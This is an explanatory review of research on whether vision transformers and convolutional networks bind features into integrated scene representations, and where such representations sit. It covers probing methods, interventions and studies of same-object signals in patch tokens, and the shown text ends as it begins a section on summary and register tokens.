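# Scene representations in vision models: whether they are whole, and whether they are kept in one place

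## What the question means and how it is tested

A vision model is a neural network that takes in an image as a grid of pixel values and produces an output such as a label, a caption, a depth map, or a set of vectors for another program to use. The network represents the image internally as many numbers, and in most designs nearly all of them are initially tied to small regions of the image. No part of the network is designed to represent the scene as a whole. Researchers disagree about whether the numbers together represent the whole scene and, if they do, whether that representation is in one place.

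A picture of a red square and a blue circle contains the same features as a picture of a blue square and a red circle: red, blue, square and circle. A system that kept only a list of features could not tell the two pictures apart. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this with two codes. The feature code has one entry per feature, set to 1 if the feature occurs anywhere in the scene, so both pictures have the code (1, 1, 1, 1). The object code has one entry per possible object. If the order is red square, blue square, red circle, blue circle, then the first picture is (1, 0, 0, 1) and the second is (0, 1, 1, 0). Seven different object codes fit this feature code (these two, four with three objects, and one with all four), and the number grows quickly with more colours and shapes.

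Even the object code doesn't specify whether the square is to the left of the circle, unless position counts as a feature. An integrated scene representation would jointly encode the objects, their features and their arrangement.

There are roughly three views about what trained networks do. The first is that they represent the scene, but spread the representation over the vectors for many image regions. The second is that large models gather it into a few vectors. The third is that networks rely on local evidence and never combine it into a representation of the scene.

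### The binding problem

Psychologists studied this question in human vision before it was asked about the networks. Treisman and Gelade (1980), in *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*, proposed that people register features such as colour and orientation in parallel across the whole visual field, but join them into objects only where attention is focused, one location at a time. In one experiment, six people searched cards bearing 1, 5, 15 or 30 coloured letters. When the target was a green T among green Xs and brown Ts, neither colour nor shape alone identified it, and search time rose linearly with the number of letters, at a rate that Treisman and Gelade put at about 60 milliseconds per letter scanned. When the target was anything blue or any letter S, each extra letter added only about 3 milliseconds on the cards that contained a target. People therefore seem to find single features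 faster than combinations. The theory also predicts illusory conjunctions, in which people combine features from different objects. A person who sees the red square and the blue circle too briefly, or while attending to something else, may report a blue square.

Psychologists call this the binding problem, which concerns how we "select and integrate the separate features of objects in the correct combinations" (Treisman, 1998, *Feature binding, attention and object perception*).

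Christoph von der Malsburg, a theorist of neural computation, saw the same difficulty in the standard theory of the brain. In *The Correlation Theory of Brain Function* (1981), he argued that the theory had no way to express a relation between active cells, such as their standing for parts of the same object. His later review, *Binding in Models of Perception and Brain Function*, illustrates this with an example from Frank Rosenblatt, who built some of the first neural networks. In the example, a visual system has just four cells. One fires if there is a triangle anywhere, one if there is a square anywhere, one if there is any object in the upper half of the view, and one if there is any object in the lower half. An output cell that should detect a square in the upper half can only check whether the "square" and "upper" cells are both active. When a triangle appears above a square, all four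 cells fire, so the output cell responds even though the square is in the lower half.

Adding a cell for every combination of features fixes this only for small problems, because the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of features. With 8 colours, 8 shapes, 10 sizes and 100 positions, there are 126 features but 64,000 possible single objects, and even more possible scenes with two objects. Von der Malsburg preferred to use timing, with cells that describe the same object firing in synchrony. The standard networks discussed here have no firing times, so any binding they do must be in the values of their vectors.

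Some neuroscientists doubt that there is a binding problem. Scholte and de Haan (2025), in *Beyond binding*, argue that the problem comes from picturing the visual cortex as separate modules for colour, shape and motion. If most cells respond to several features at once, the features are never separated and don't need to be recombined. They point to deep networks, which do well at visual tasks without any explicit binding step. Arnold (2026), in *Suggestions that there is no visual binding problem ignore evidence*, replies that people demonstrably bind features incorrectly. In one illusion, the red and green dots at the centre of a display drift in opposite directions, and the dots at the edges do the reverse. Viewers who look at the centre can see all the red dots drifting the same way. Arnold also doubts that deep networks tell us much about human vision. That seems fair, and for the same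 reason illusions in people are not much evidence about networks.

Scholte and de Haan (2026), in a letter also titled *Beyond binding*, distinguish two meanings of "binding", and this distinction does carry over to networks. Binding can mean an explicit operation that joins separately stored features, or only that combinations can be read from a population of cells that each respond to several things. A network might well represent "red square" in the second sense without any identifiable step that attached red to square. Most of the work on networks concerns this second, weaker sense, namely whether the network represents which features, or which patches of the image, belong to the same object.

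Features can be bound without being brought together in one place. Dennett, a philosopher, and Kinsbourne, a neurologist, argued in 1992 against the idea of a place in the brain where "it all comes together" for an inner observer. They note that the brain has no such place anatomically, and that positing one would leave unexplained how the observer sees the assembled picture. The brain still has to compare and bind what its regions pick out, but on their view distributed processes do this. Their subject was consciousness, and the anatomical argument does not apply to artificial networks, some of which have a central vector by design. The logical argument does apply. A network could represent a whole scene even though no single part of it does.

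### From pixels to vectors

A convolutional network, the dominant design in computer vision through the 2010s, processes an image with filters. A filter is a small grid of weights, often 3 by 3. The network slides it across the image, and at every position multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products. This produces a map with high values wherever the local pattern matches the filter. Each layer has many filters, each producing a map, and the next layer's filters run over those maps.

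A unit in the first layer therefore depends on a region 3 pixels wide, a unit in the second layer on a region 5 pixels wide, and a unit in the third on a region 7 pixels wide. This region is the unit's receptive field. Pooling keeps only the largest value, or the average, of each 2-by-2 block. This halves the width of the map, so every later filter step covers twice as much of the image and receptive fields grow faster. Many convolutional networks finish by averaging each map over all positions, which leaves one number per map. A last layer turns these numbers into scores for "dog", "car" and so on.

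Our two pictures could become indistinguishable at the final average. If the last layer had one map for red, one for blue, one for squares and one for circles, the four averages would be the same for both pictures. If the network has instead learned a map that responds specifically to red squares, the averages differ. Whether the pictures remain distinguishable therefore depends on what the network has learned, not on its architecture alone.

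The vision transformer removes most of the built-in locality. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut an image of H by W pixels into squares of P by P pixels, which gives N = HW/P² patches. A 224-by-224 image with 16-pixel patches yields 196. A learned matrix maps the 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers in each colour patch to a vector of fixed length (1,024 in their "Large" model). The model keeps one such vector, called a patch token, for every patch and updates it at every layer. It also adds a learned position code to each token. At the start of training these codes contain no information about the two-dimensional layout of the image, so the model has to learn all the spatial relations between patches from data.

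Tokens exchange information through attention. An attention head uses three learned matrices to compute, from each token i, a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The weight that token i places on token j is

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

where d is the length of the query vector. The head's output for token i is the weighted sum of values, $\sum_j a_{ij} v_j$. If there are three tokens and the scaled products of query and key are 2, 0 and 0, the weights come to about 0.79 for the first token and 0.11 for each of the others. In effect the head copies information into token i, mostly from tokens whose keys match its query. The Large model has 16 such heads in each of its 24 layers.

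After attention comes a small network that works on each token separately. Leaving out a normalisation step, one layer does this to the token vectors z:

$$z' = z + \text{attention}(z), \qquad z_{\text{next}} = z' + \text{MLP}(z')$$

Both steps add to the running vector rather than overwrite it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described language models this way and called the running vector the residual stream, a name that is now also used for vision models.

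Information passes between tokens only through attention, which has no distance limit, so a patch token can take in content from the far side of the image in the first layer. By layer 20, a vector that began as an encoding of a patch of sky may contain information about a dog at the bottom of the image, so it is risky to assume that a patch token still represents its patch.

The vision transformer of Dosovitskiy and colleagues also has one token with no patch, the summary token, usually written [CLS]. It starts as the same learned vector for every image and collects information through attention, and its final value serves as the description of the whole image. Some later models add register tokens, which also have no patches and give the network another place to store image-wide information. The summary token is the natural first place to look for a stored scene, but nothing in the design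 forces it to record layout, and if the task is only to name the main object in the picture, recording layout may help little.

The training objective matters a good deal here, and four methods come up repeatedly. In supervised training, the network learns to predict labels that people have given to images, typically one per image. CLIP trains an image network and a text network together, so that the vector for an image ends up close to the vector for its own caption and far from those of other captions. DINO uses no labels. It trains a student network to match the output of a teacher network when the two receive different crops and distortions of the same image. The teacher's weights are a slow-moving average of the student's. Masked autoencoding hides most of an image's patches and trains the network to fill in the missing pixels.

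Researchers can apply all four to the same transformer architecture, so if two of the resulting models differ on a test, the architecture cannot be the reason.

### Four separate questions

"Does this model represent the scene?" can mean at least four things, and it's easy to take evidence for one as evidence for another.

One question is whether scene content can be decoded, meaning that someone with access to the activations could work out what is in the image. Decodability alone is close to trivial, because the pixels already contain all of that content. Huang and colleagues prove that in a deterministic network, no layer can hold more information about which objects are present than the image did. Layers can only preserve that information, lose it, or put it into a more convenient form. How much a successful decoding shows therefore depends on how limited the decoder is. If a very simple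 readout succeeds, the network has already done most of the processing needed to extract the content.

Integration also requires the network to represent which features belong together. A decoder might recover all the colours and shapes perfectly and still be at chance on whether the square is the red one. The network would then represent a list of features rather than a scene. The test has to keep the features the same and vary how they are combined, as the two pictures do.

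Localisation is about where the content is in the model, and use is about whether the model's output depends on it. A network that answers "square" to both pictures could represent the correct pairing of colour and shape in every layer without using it to answer.

"Localised" needs some unpacking, since people use it in several senses.

- Content can be localised in tokens, meaning that it sits in the summary token or a handful of others and is absent from the rest.
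- It can be localised in units: particular coordinates of the vectors, particular channels of a convolutional network, or particular attention heads.
- It can be localised in layers. The information might be easy to read halfway up the network and hard to read near the output.
- Or it can sit in a dedicated module that a designer has added for the purpose, such as a memory bank, or the "slots" of Slot Attention, a small set of vectors that compete for the image's tokens.

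Within a single model, a signal can be localised in some of these ways but not others. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) looked for a signal in patch tokens that indicates whether two patches belong to the same object. In DINOv2-Large, the signal was easiest to read about 78% of the way up the network, so it is somewhat localised by layer. A readout that could combine coordinates freely did better than one that had to treat each coordinate separately, so the signal is not confined to a few units. It is also not localised in tokens, because it is a relation between them. But it seems to occupy only a few directions in the vector space. In a test image with four identical red cars, the differences between corresponding patches of the cars fell into separate clusters along just three directions. This last result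 comes from one constructed image, so I would give it less weight than the others.

A localised scene store, in the strong sense, would be a small, identifiable part of the network that holds the scene and that later computation depends on. Showing that a model has one requires evidence both that the part holds the scene and that later computation depends on it.

### Probes

Researchers usually decode content with a probe, a small classifier or regressor trained on a network's activations while the network's own weights stay frozen. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the activation vector $x$ by a weight, adds up the results and a bias $b$, and converts the sum into a probability with the sigmoid function: $\sigma(w \cdot x + b)$. If the probe predicts the content accurately, the content lies along a fixed direction in the vector space.

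A linear probe can't compare two patches. Suppose patches a and a′ come from one object, patches c and c′ come from another, and a probe must classify whether two patches x and y belong to the same object. Li and colleagues test a linear probe of the form $\sigma(w \cdot x + w \cdot y + b)$. Before the sigmoid, its scores for the matching pairs (a, a′) and (c, c′) have the same sum as its scores for the mismatched pairs (a, c) and (a′, c′), because both sums contain the same four patch terms. The probe therefore cannot put both matching pairs above a threshold and both mismatched pairs below it. A quadratic probe, $\sigma(x^\top W y + b)$, multiplies entries of one vector by entries of the other, which lets it detect agreement between them. This matters because attention scores are also products of two token vectors, so the next layer's attention could in principle use what a quadratic probe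 can decode.

A probe that took in every number from all the patch tokens would need far too many weights, so Huang and colleagues use an attention probe. It learns a query, scores each patch token against it, takes a weighted average of the tokens, and applies a quadratic readout to the average. They found that when the object in question was present, its patch almost always received the highest weight. The method is a sensible way to test what the patch tokens contain collectively, but the probe does its own search over the image. Its success shows that the tokens contain the information, and leaves open whether the model itself ever brings that information together.

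This is one case of a general danger that a strong probe may compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the network. In the extreme, a large enough "probe" trained on raw pixels is an object detector, and its success is not evidence about any other network. Huang and colleagues compared probes of different strength on the same summary token, asking which coloured shapes were in the image. The linear probe removed 37.4% of the errors of a trivial guess, the quadratic probe removed 63.0%, and a deep network with nearly 3,000 times as many parameters as the linear probe removed 64.4%. The deep network's small gain over the quadratic probe suggests that the quadratic probe was finding structure already in the token. The linear probe alone would have led to a large underestimate of what the token held.

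Raw accuracy figures mean little without a baseline. Li and colleagues report 90.2% accuracy at telling whether two patches belong to the same object in DINOv2-Large. That sounds nearly perfect, but most pairs of patches in their images come from different objects, and a probe that always answered "different" would score 72.6%. The right comparison is with this majority-class baseline:

$$\text{error reduction} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

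which here gives 17.6/27.4, or about 64%. For a transformer trained by masked autoencoding they report 76.3%, an error reduction of only about 14%. The two raw scores look like a good result and a fairly good one. Against the baseline, the second is close to nothing.

Another control is to run the same probe on a network with the same architecture but random, untrained weights. Random weights scramble an image without erasing it, and a capable probe can often recover a fair amount of the information. Only the improvement over the untrained network can be attributed to training. This control matters when a test has shortcuts. For instance, neighbouring patches usually belong to the same object, so a probe that used only the distance between two patches would probably beat the majority baseline. The comparison with masked autoencoding is a partial control of the same kind, since it shows that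 the transformer architecture alone doesn't guarantee a strong signal.

Probes can also memorise, so Huang and colleagues test on sets of features that did not occur together in the training images.

None of these controls tests whether the model uses the information the probe finds. Huang and colleagues state that high probe performance may reflect information that the model's own readout cannot access.

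### Interventions

To find out what the output depends on, researchers change activations inside a running model and watch what happens.

The bluntest method is ablation. Researchers set a token, a unit or an attention head to zero, replace it with its average over many images, or shuffle its values among positions, then measure how much worse the output gets. Li and colleagues used their probe to pick out the part of each patch token that carries the same-object signal, and shuffled that part among the patches at layer 18 of DINOv2-Large. They then retrained a segmentation readout, and its average overlap with the true outlines of individual objects was 28.2%, down from 35.1% without the shuffling. When they instead pushed the signal towards its correct value for each object, the overlap rose to 37.0%. It's good that the effect runs in both directions, but Li and colleagues do not claim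 to have shown a causal link between binding and performance. I think they are right not to, because shuffling moves everything that shares those directions in the vector space and can put the network into a state that no real image would produce.

Interpreting the effects of deleting a token raises a problem similar to one neuroscientists have faced for over a century with brain injuries. Scholte and de Haan point out that when damage to a region impairs colour vision, this shows that the region matters a lot for colour, but not that colour was stored only there or that the region handled nothing else.

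Activation patching, which is unrelated to image patches, is more precise. Researchers run the model on the picture with the red square and save its activations. They then run it on the picture with the blue square, but replace one token's activation at one layer with the saved one. If the answer changes from "blue square" to "red square", that token at that layer carried the relevant difference, and the rest of the model used it. Both pictures have the same list of features, so the list can't explain a change in the answer. The inserted vector is also one that the model produces for some image, which is an advantage over using zeros.

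Attention knockout stops chosen tokens from taking information directly from certain others. It sets the corresponding attention scores to minus infinity before the exponential, so that the attention weights become exactly zero. If the answer stays the same when the summary token is blocked from attending to any other token after layer 12, then the summary token had already received whatever it needed for that answer. Blocking only some of the connections is less conclusive, because information can still pass through a third token.

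A small example shows why all this is necessary, and why reading the scene from one token does not prove that it is stored only there. Let s be +1 for the picture with the red square and −1 for the picture with the blue square. A toy model has a summary token and two patch tokens, and by the last layer each of the three contains s. The model computes a score of 0.2 × summary + 0.4 × patch 1 + 0.4 × patch 2, and answers "red square" if the score is positive. A probe on the summary token is right 100% of the time. Here is what happens when one intervenes while the model processes the red-square picture:

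| Change to the tokens | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | red square |
| Set the summary token to zero | 0.8 | red square |
| Overwrite the summary token from the other picture | 0.6 | red square |
| Set both patch tokens to zero | 0.2 | red square |
| Overwrite both patch tokens from the other picture | −0.6 | blue square |

The summary token holds the answer perfectly, but no intervention on it alone changes the model's output. Deleting the patch tokens (fourth row) also leaves the answer intact, because the summary token can supply it in their absence. Only overwriting the patch tokens shows that the model normally relies on them.

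The opposite mistake, missing information that is present, is just as easy to make. Suppose patch 1 contains a number r that is +1 or −1 at random from image to image, and patch 2 contains r × s. A probe on either token alone is at chance, and a linear probe on the pair can get at most three of the four possible cases right. The product of the two numbers is r² × s, which always equals s. The two tokens together therefore contain the full pairing of colour and shape, but someone who probed them one at a time would report that it was missing.

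Showing that a model stores the scene in a single token requires three results: the scene can be read from that token, a probe that can multiply cannot read it from all the other tokens together, and overwriting that token alone changes the model's answer. Only the first holds for the summary token in the first example.

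## The view that scene structure is spread across image patches

Most objects in a photograph cover many patches. If a vision transformer represents objects, something in the tokens has to link the patches that each object covers. Attention compares pairs of tokens, so a transformer could use such links without any extra components.

Suppose each patch token contains the colour, local shape and position of its patch, and a component that matches across patches of the same object. An attention head could then attend from a corner of the square to the patches that match it, and copy their colour into the corner's token. It would copy red in one picture and blue in the other, although no token describes the whole picture. On this view, a separate scene store would only duplicate what the patch tokens already contain.

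The scheme also lets the network represent relations between patches without storing each one separately. An image cut into 1,369 patches has 936,396 pairs, but the network needs only one vector per patch, from which any layer can compute the relation for the pairs that matter.

All of this shows only that transformers could represent scenes this way. The evidence that trained ones do so started with pictures of attention.

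### Attention maps that outline objects

In *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) introduced DINO and looked at which patches the summary token attended to in the last layer. The attention maps often traced the outline of the main object, although DINO trains without labels. The researchers kept the patches that together received 60% of a head's attention and compared that region with an outline drawn by people. The score was the area common to both regions divided by the area covered by either. The best head of a small DINO transformer scored 45.9%, while the same architecture scored 27.3% when trained on labels and 22.0% with random weights.

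The summary token's attention maps are better evidence about the patch tokens than about the summary token itself. Each head compares a single query from the summary token with the keys of all the patches, so the weights can differ between object and background only if the patches' keys differ. The summary token then receives a weighted average of the patches' values, which may well lose the object's outline.

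*Teaching Matters* (2022) found that masked autoencoding and two other label-free methods, MoCo and BEiT, can produce maps that overlap with objects about as well as DINO's, and that the overlap levels off around layers 3 to 6.

Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2023), in *Affinity-based Attention in Self-supervised Transformers Predicts Dynamics of Object Grouping in Humans*, compared patches directly, without the summary token. They showed 72 students photographs with two dots and asked whether both dots lay on the same object. For the models, they computed the dot product between the features of the patch under one dot and those of every other patch, then checked whether the patches with high products were the ones on the same object. DINOv2, the successor to DINO, did best, and a masked autoencoder beat the original DINO. Two convolutional networks did poorly, including one trained with the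 DINO method. This suggests that the transformer architecture matters as well as the training objective, though the features for the convolutional networks came from only one intermediate block.

### Probing pairs of patches

Similarity is a rough guide to objects. Two patches of grass on either side of a dog look alike, while a person's striped shirt and plain trousers do not. Li and colleagues therefore trained probes on the relation itself, which they call IsSameObject. It is a function that takes two token vectors from the same layer and returns a number between 0 and 1, the probability that the two patches belong to the same object:

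$$\phi: \mathbb{R}^d \times \mathbb{R}^d \to [0,1], \qquad \phi(x,y) = \phi(y,x)$$

The training data came from ADE20K, a collection of scene photographs with outlined objects. Li and colleagues compared four kinds of probe:

- Linear: the sum of a separate score for each patch, as described earlier.
- Diagonal quadratic: $\sigma(\sum_i w_i x_i y_i + b)$, which compares each coordinate of one vector only with the same coordinate of the other.
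- Full quadratic: $\sigma(\sum_k s_k (u_k \cdot x)(u_k \cdot y) + b)$, where the probe learns the directions $u_k$ and each $s_k$ is +1 or −1.
- Pointwise: the probe turns each vector into probabilities over labels, $p = \text{softmax}(W_c x + b)$ and $q = \text{softmax}(W_c y + b)$, and returns $\sum_c p(c)\,q(c)$, the chance that both patches get the same label.

In DINOv2-Large, the full quadratic probe performed best of the four probes from the middle layers onward. The linear probe did worse for the reason given earlier.

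The full probe outperforms the diagonal one, which is the evidence that the signal is not confined to a few units. Suppose the object signal is the sum of the first two coordinates. Comparing patches $x$ and $y$ then means computing $(x_1 + x_2)(y_1 + y_2)$, which includes the cross terms $x_1 y_2$ and $x_2 y_1$. A diagonal probe leaves out these terms, so it captures only part of the signal.

The pointwise probes test a rival account, in which the network first labels each patch and two patches belong to the same object if their labels match. One version used class labels such as "car". It cannot tell two cars apart, and it did worse than the quadratic probe, so the tokens contain more than class information. The other version gave each object in the image its own number, and it also did worse. Li and colleagues conclude that the network represents a relation between patches rather than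 a name for each object. The second result is less decisive, because the numbers are arbitrary and the probe may have done worse only because it was harder to learn which number goes with which object.

The results for seven models were as follows. The third column gives the error reduction against the 72.6% baseline.

| Model | Accuracy | Errors removed | Best layer (0 = bottom, 1 = top) |
|---|---|---|---|
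| DINOv2-Small | 86.7% | 51% | 1.00 |
| DINOv2-Base | 87.5% | 54% | 0.82 |
| DINOv2-Large | 90.2% | 64% | 0.78 |
| DINOv2-Giant | 88.8% | 59% | 0.77 |
| Supervised, Large | 84.2% | 42% | 0.39 |
| CLIP, Large | 82.9% | 38% | 0.65 |
| Masked autoencoder, Large | 76.3% | 14% | 0.13 |

Training on a single label per image was enough to produce a fairly strong signal. Li and colleagues suggest that DINO does better because its training rewards features that stay the same across different crops of an object, but they did not test this. CLIP may do worse partly because of the set-up. It takes small images, so Li and colleagues cut each photograph into several crops, and patches in different crops cannot exchange information. DINOv2 received each photograph whole.

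The masked autoencoder's result is even weaker than it looks, because a rule with one threshold on the distance between two patch embeddings scored 77.16%, slightly better than the trained probe. Li and colleagues also tried cosine similarity, dot products and the model's own attention scores in place of the probe on DINOv2-Large, and all did worse than the quadratic probe. But each had only one adjustable number, so they were weak baselines.

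The probes show that the patch tokens of some models contain a good deal of information about grouping. This does not settle whether the tokens also record which colour goes with which shape.

### Two identical cars

Two copies of the same car in one image make a hard test because they share the same class and appearance. Li and colleagues show that only position can separate them. Without a position code, two patches with the same pixels start as the same vector. They then have the same query, key and value, so they place the same weights on the same tokens and receive the same output. The two vectors therefore stay equal through every layer.

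To isolate the grouping signal, Li and colleagues assume that each token vector is a sum of two parts:

$$h(x) = f(x) + b(x)$$

Here f contains the features of the patch, such as texture and shape, and b contains whatever determines which other patches it belongs with. For matching patches of two identical cars A and B, the features should nearly cancel, which leaves

$$h(x_A) - h(x_B) \approx b(x_A) - b(x_B)$$

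This is the reasoning behind the image of four identical red cars, where the differences fell into three clusters. But the split assigns any difference in position to b. If every token contained the coordinates of its patch, each patch of car B would differ from its counterpart in car A by the same shift, and the differences would cluster in the same way. We therefore can't tell from the clusters whether the network has marked the cars as separate objects or only recorded where the patches are. The trained probe is better evidence, because it learned from ordinary photographs which directions separate objects.

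Li and colleagues then used the trained probe on an image with two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. In the early layers of DINOv2-Large, the probe grouped patches whose surfaces looked alike, so it put the boat's hull with the cars. In the middle layers, it grouped patches by individual object. Towards the top, it grouped them by class, and increasingly counted all the red cars as one object.

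A simpler image, with two identical cars and a boat, shows how this happens. Before layer 12, pairs of patches from different cars score near 0, as they should, but pairs from the same car don't yet score reliably high. As the scores within each car rise, the scores between the cars rise too, and many are close to 1 by the last layer. Patch coordinates also become harder to decode, and the error jumps markedly at layer 21 of 24. Li and colleagues propose that the network uses position to separate objects and then discards it in favour of information about class. This fits the symmetry argument well, though the evidence for the merging comes from a couple of constructed images. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (Singal, 2026) provides some support from ordinary photographs, in which the same-object signal falls with distance until it reaches a floor that tracks class.

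An integrated scene representation has to keep two cars apart and record where they are. In DINOv2-Large, separating and locating the cars both seem to be easier from the middle layers than from the last layer, which complicates the view that the patch tokens amount to a scene representation. A program that reads only the last layer might detect cars but have trouble counting them.

### Whether the network uses the signal

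If attention relies on the same-object signal, patches that the probe assigns to one object should attend to each other more in the next layer. Li and colleagues tested this on the image with two cars and a boat, and report correlations of 0.163 and 0.201 in the middle layers. They interpret this as the model using the signal to allocate attention. The correlations are statistically reliable, but they correspond to only 3% to 4% of the variance in attention weights. They could also arise because similar-looking patches tend both to attend to each other and to belong to the same object. A weak correlation would be expected in any case, since attention does many other things.

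Li and colleagues ran the shuffling experiment described earlier on half of the patches and on all of them. They measured how well a retrained readout classified each patch, how well another outlined individual objects, and the part of DINOv2's training loss that compares student and teacher.

| Patches shuffled | Class segmentation | Instance segmentation | DINO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1% | 35.1% | 0.618 |
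| Half | 41.0% | 31.4% | 0.659 |
| All | 39.2% | 28.2% | 0.675 |

Shuffling reduced performance on outlining individual objects by about 20% in relative terms, compared with 11% for class. This is expected if the shuffled part helps to keep objects apart. The training loss also rose, and because measuring it involves no new readout, the rise shows that something in those directions matters for the task DINOv2 was trained on.

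Li and colleagues also did the reverse, using the true outlines to replace the grouping part of each token with its average over the object. Instance segmentation improved. Class segmentation rose to 44.9% when they mixed the average half and half with the original, but fell to 43.6% when they used the average alone. The directions that the probe reads therefore seem to contain some information besides object membership, which the clean split into f and b leaves out.

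Another reason for caution about cause and effect is that the table compares shuffling only with no shuffling. The evidence would be stronger if the table also showed the effect of shuffling an arbitrary part of each token of the same size, since that might do some damage too.

### How patches become linked

None of this explains how a transformer determines which patches belong together. One cue people use is continuity. Pieces of edge that line up into a smooth curve probably belong to the same thing. *I Walk the Line* (Tartaglini and Lepori, 2026) tested whether vision transformers use this cue too.

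Each generated image contained two copies of the same random blob, in the same colour and only 5 to 12 pixels apart, so that neither appearance nor distance would show which patches belonged together. Quadratic probes were trained on these images, then tested on new ones and on two scrambled versions. One version rotated each patch of a blob in place, and the other shuffled the patches among the blob's positions. Both changes break the blob's outline but keep the contents of its patches and its general location.

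Across seven models, the probes' best accuracy was 90.4% to 99.0% on whole blobs and 81.3% to 87.3% on scrambled ones, where chance was about 50%. Scrambling lowered accuracy by 6.1 to 11.9 points for blobs and by 9.4 to 16.6 points for open curves. Continuity therefore helps, but most of the probes' accuracy remains without it. Some of the drop may instead have occurred because the scrambled images differed from the whole shapes used to train the probes.

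Next, Tartaglini and Lepori looked for attention heads that respond to continuity. They took one patch on the border of a blob and slid it along a path, with t = 0 as the point where its edge lined up with the edges in the neighbouring patches. At each step they recorded A(t), the largest attention weight from those neighbours to the moving patch. They then repeated this with the moving patch rotated by a quarter turn in either direction, which keeps its pixels but breaks the curve. The sensitivity index of a head is the ratio of the two, with a minimum of 1:

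$$S(t) = \max\left(1, \frac{A_{\text{aligned}}(t)}{A_{\text{rotated}}(t)}\right)$$

If a neighbour gives the patch 24% of its attention when the curve continues and 3% when it does not, the index is 8. For some heads, the index was high at t = 0 and fell steadily as the patch moved out of line. Most of these heads were in the first four layers. In untrained transformers, every head scored 1 except in the first layer, where tokens still mostly reflect raw pixels. The same heads tended to score highly on blobs, open curves and photographs of real objects, with an average correlation of 0.664 between datasets, so it is unlikely that they respond only to some quirk of the blobs.

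To test whether the heads contribute to grouping, Tartaglini and Lepori replaced the outputs of the five most sensitive heads in the layers below each probe with an average. In every model, this reduced the probe's accuracy more on whole blobs than on scrambled ones in at least one layer. The effect was also typically more selective than that of removing random heads from the same layers. But the headline results are for the most favourable layer in each model, and some of the random sets probably included contour-following heads, since many models have more than five. Tartaglini and Lepori call the results positive but somewhat preliminary. Because the experiment measures probe accuracy, it shows that these heads help create the signal, but not what the model does with it.

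Linking up a contour does not determine which side of it is the object. *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) measured how strongly each attention head pushes a model towards completing a shape as convex or as concave. Early heads showed almost no bias either way. Later heads pushed in both directions, and their combined effect favoured the convex shape. So the network may determine which side is the object after it links up the contour.

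The masked autoencoder did best on the blobs, with 99.0%, although it came last on photographs in the tests by Li and colleagues. The two sets of tests used different model sizes, but the difference in images is a more likely explanation. Each blob has one colour and a clean edge, so low-level cues are enough to find it. A person in a photograph is made up of skin, hair and clothing, and grouping those requires some knowledge of what people look like. Masked autoencoding may teach grouping by low-level cues much better than grouping that requires such knowledge.

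### Comparing patches without a trained probe

When a trained probe finds structure in a model's patches, the probe may have computed some of that structure itself. Methods for finding objects without labels avoid this problem because they compare the patches directly. One of them, TokenCut, links patches whose last-layer keys are similar and cuts the resulting graph into two groups, one of which should be the object. The usual score, CorLoc, is the percentage of images in which a box around that group overlaps well enough with the box of at least one real object.

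Rawlekar, Swain and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers*, argue that earlier methods looked in too few places. The summary token's attention map highlights stray background and misses objects, they say, because its training rewards a good summary of the image, and that doesn't require precise outlines. They instead computed the similarity between patches three times in every head, using queries, keys and values:

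$$A_r = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{\tilde r\,\tilde r^{\top}}{\tau}\right), \qquad r \in \{q, k, v\}$$

Here $\tilde r$ contains the patches' vectors scaled to length 1, and τ controls how sharply the weights concentrate. All three maps showed objects, and their average worked better than any one alone. Rawlekar and colleagues then grouped all the network's heads by their averaged maps and selected the group with the most heads from the last layer. Four of the last layer's 12 heads mostly fell outside this group, while many heads from the three layers before it fell inside.

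Using the selected heads in TokenCut raised CorLoc for DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, from 26.0% to 30.8% on VOC07, a standard set of photographs. Selected heads from the last layer alone reached only 27.5%, so most of the gain came from earlier layers.

That gain has not replicated consistently. Lin, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic*, tested the method on six DINOv2 and DINOv3 models with a much stronger baseline: plain TokenCut scored between 39.6% and 47.7%. The changes ranged from a loss of 5.0 points to a gain of 6.0, and three of the six models got worse. The evidence that heads in earlier layers add useful object information is therefore weak.

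The claim about the summary token is better supported. In Lin and colleagues' tests, boxes drawn from its attention map scored 14.4% for DINOv2-Base and 24.0% for DINOv3-Base, while TokenCut on the patches' keys scored 47.7% and 42.5%. The gap is large, though some of it reflects differences in how the two procedures draw boxes.

Lin and colleagues mainly wanted to know why the original DINO scores 68.7% with TokenCut, far above its successors, although the successors do better on most tasks with trained readouts. They gave the models images of pure noise and found that a few directions in the patches' keys still formed smooth patterns across the image. In DINOv2 and DINOv3, those directions account for more than half of the variation between patches on real photographs, so plain similarity between patches mostly reflects a pattern unrelated to the image. Scaling those directions down raised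 CorLoc from 47.7% to 65.4% for DINOv2-Base and from 42.5% to 68.1% for DINOv3-Base, while scaling down the same number of random directions did not help.

So the tokens did contain the information about objects, but plain similarity did not reveal it. This probably also explains why DINOv2 does so well in the tests by Li and colleagues. A quadratic probe learns which directions to compare and can ignore the rest, and an attention head can do the same with its learned query and key matrices. This is harder to reconcile with the results of Adeli and colleagues, who found DINOv2 ahead of DINO using plain dot products. However, their test started from a patch already known to lie on an object, whereas TokenCut has to divide the whole image and can easily be misled by a smooth pattern across it.

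The training objective appears to be the cause. Lin and colleagues trained pairs of small transformers on the same data in the same order. Adding a loss for predicting the features of hidden patches, as DINOv2 and DINOv3 do, kept the noise pattern strong up to the last layer and made object discovery worse.

These methods give little evidence of whether patch tokens separate one object from another. Rawlekar and colleagues note that their method divides an image only into foreground and background. The CorLoc metric is just as lenient, because a photograph of a dining room with six chairs counts as a success if the box fits one chair.

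## The view that large models gather the scene into a few tokens

In many large models, a few patch tokens lose much of the detail of their own patches and gain information about the whole image. The summary token and any registers also gain such information. A handful of vectors may therefore contain the scene, and the other patches may matter less than they seem to.
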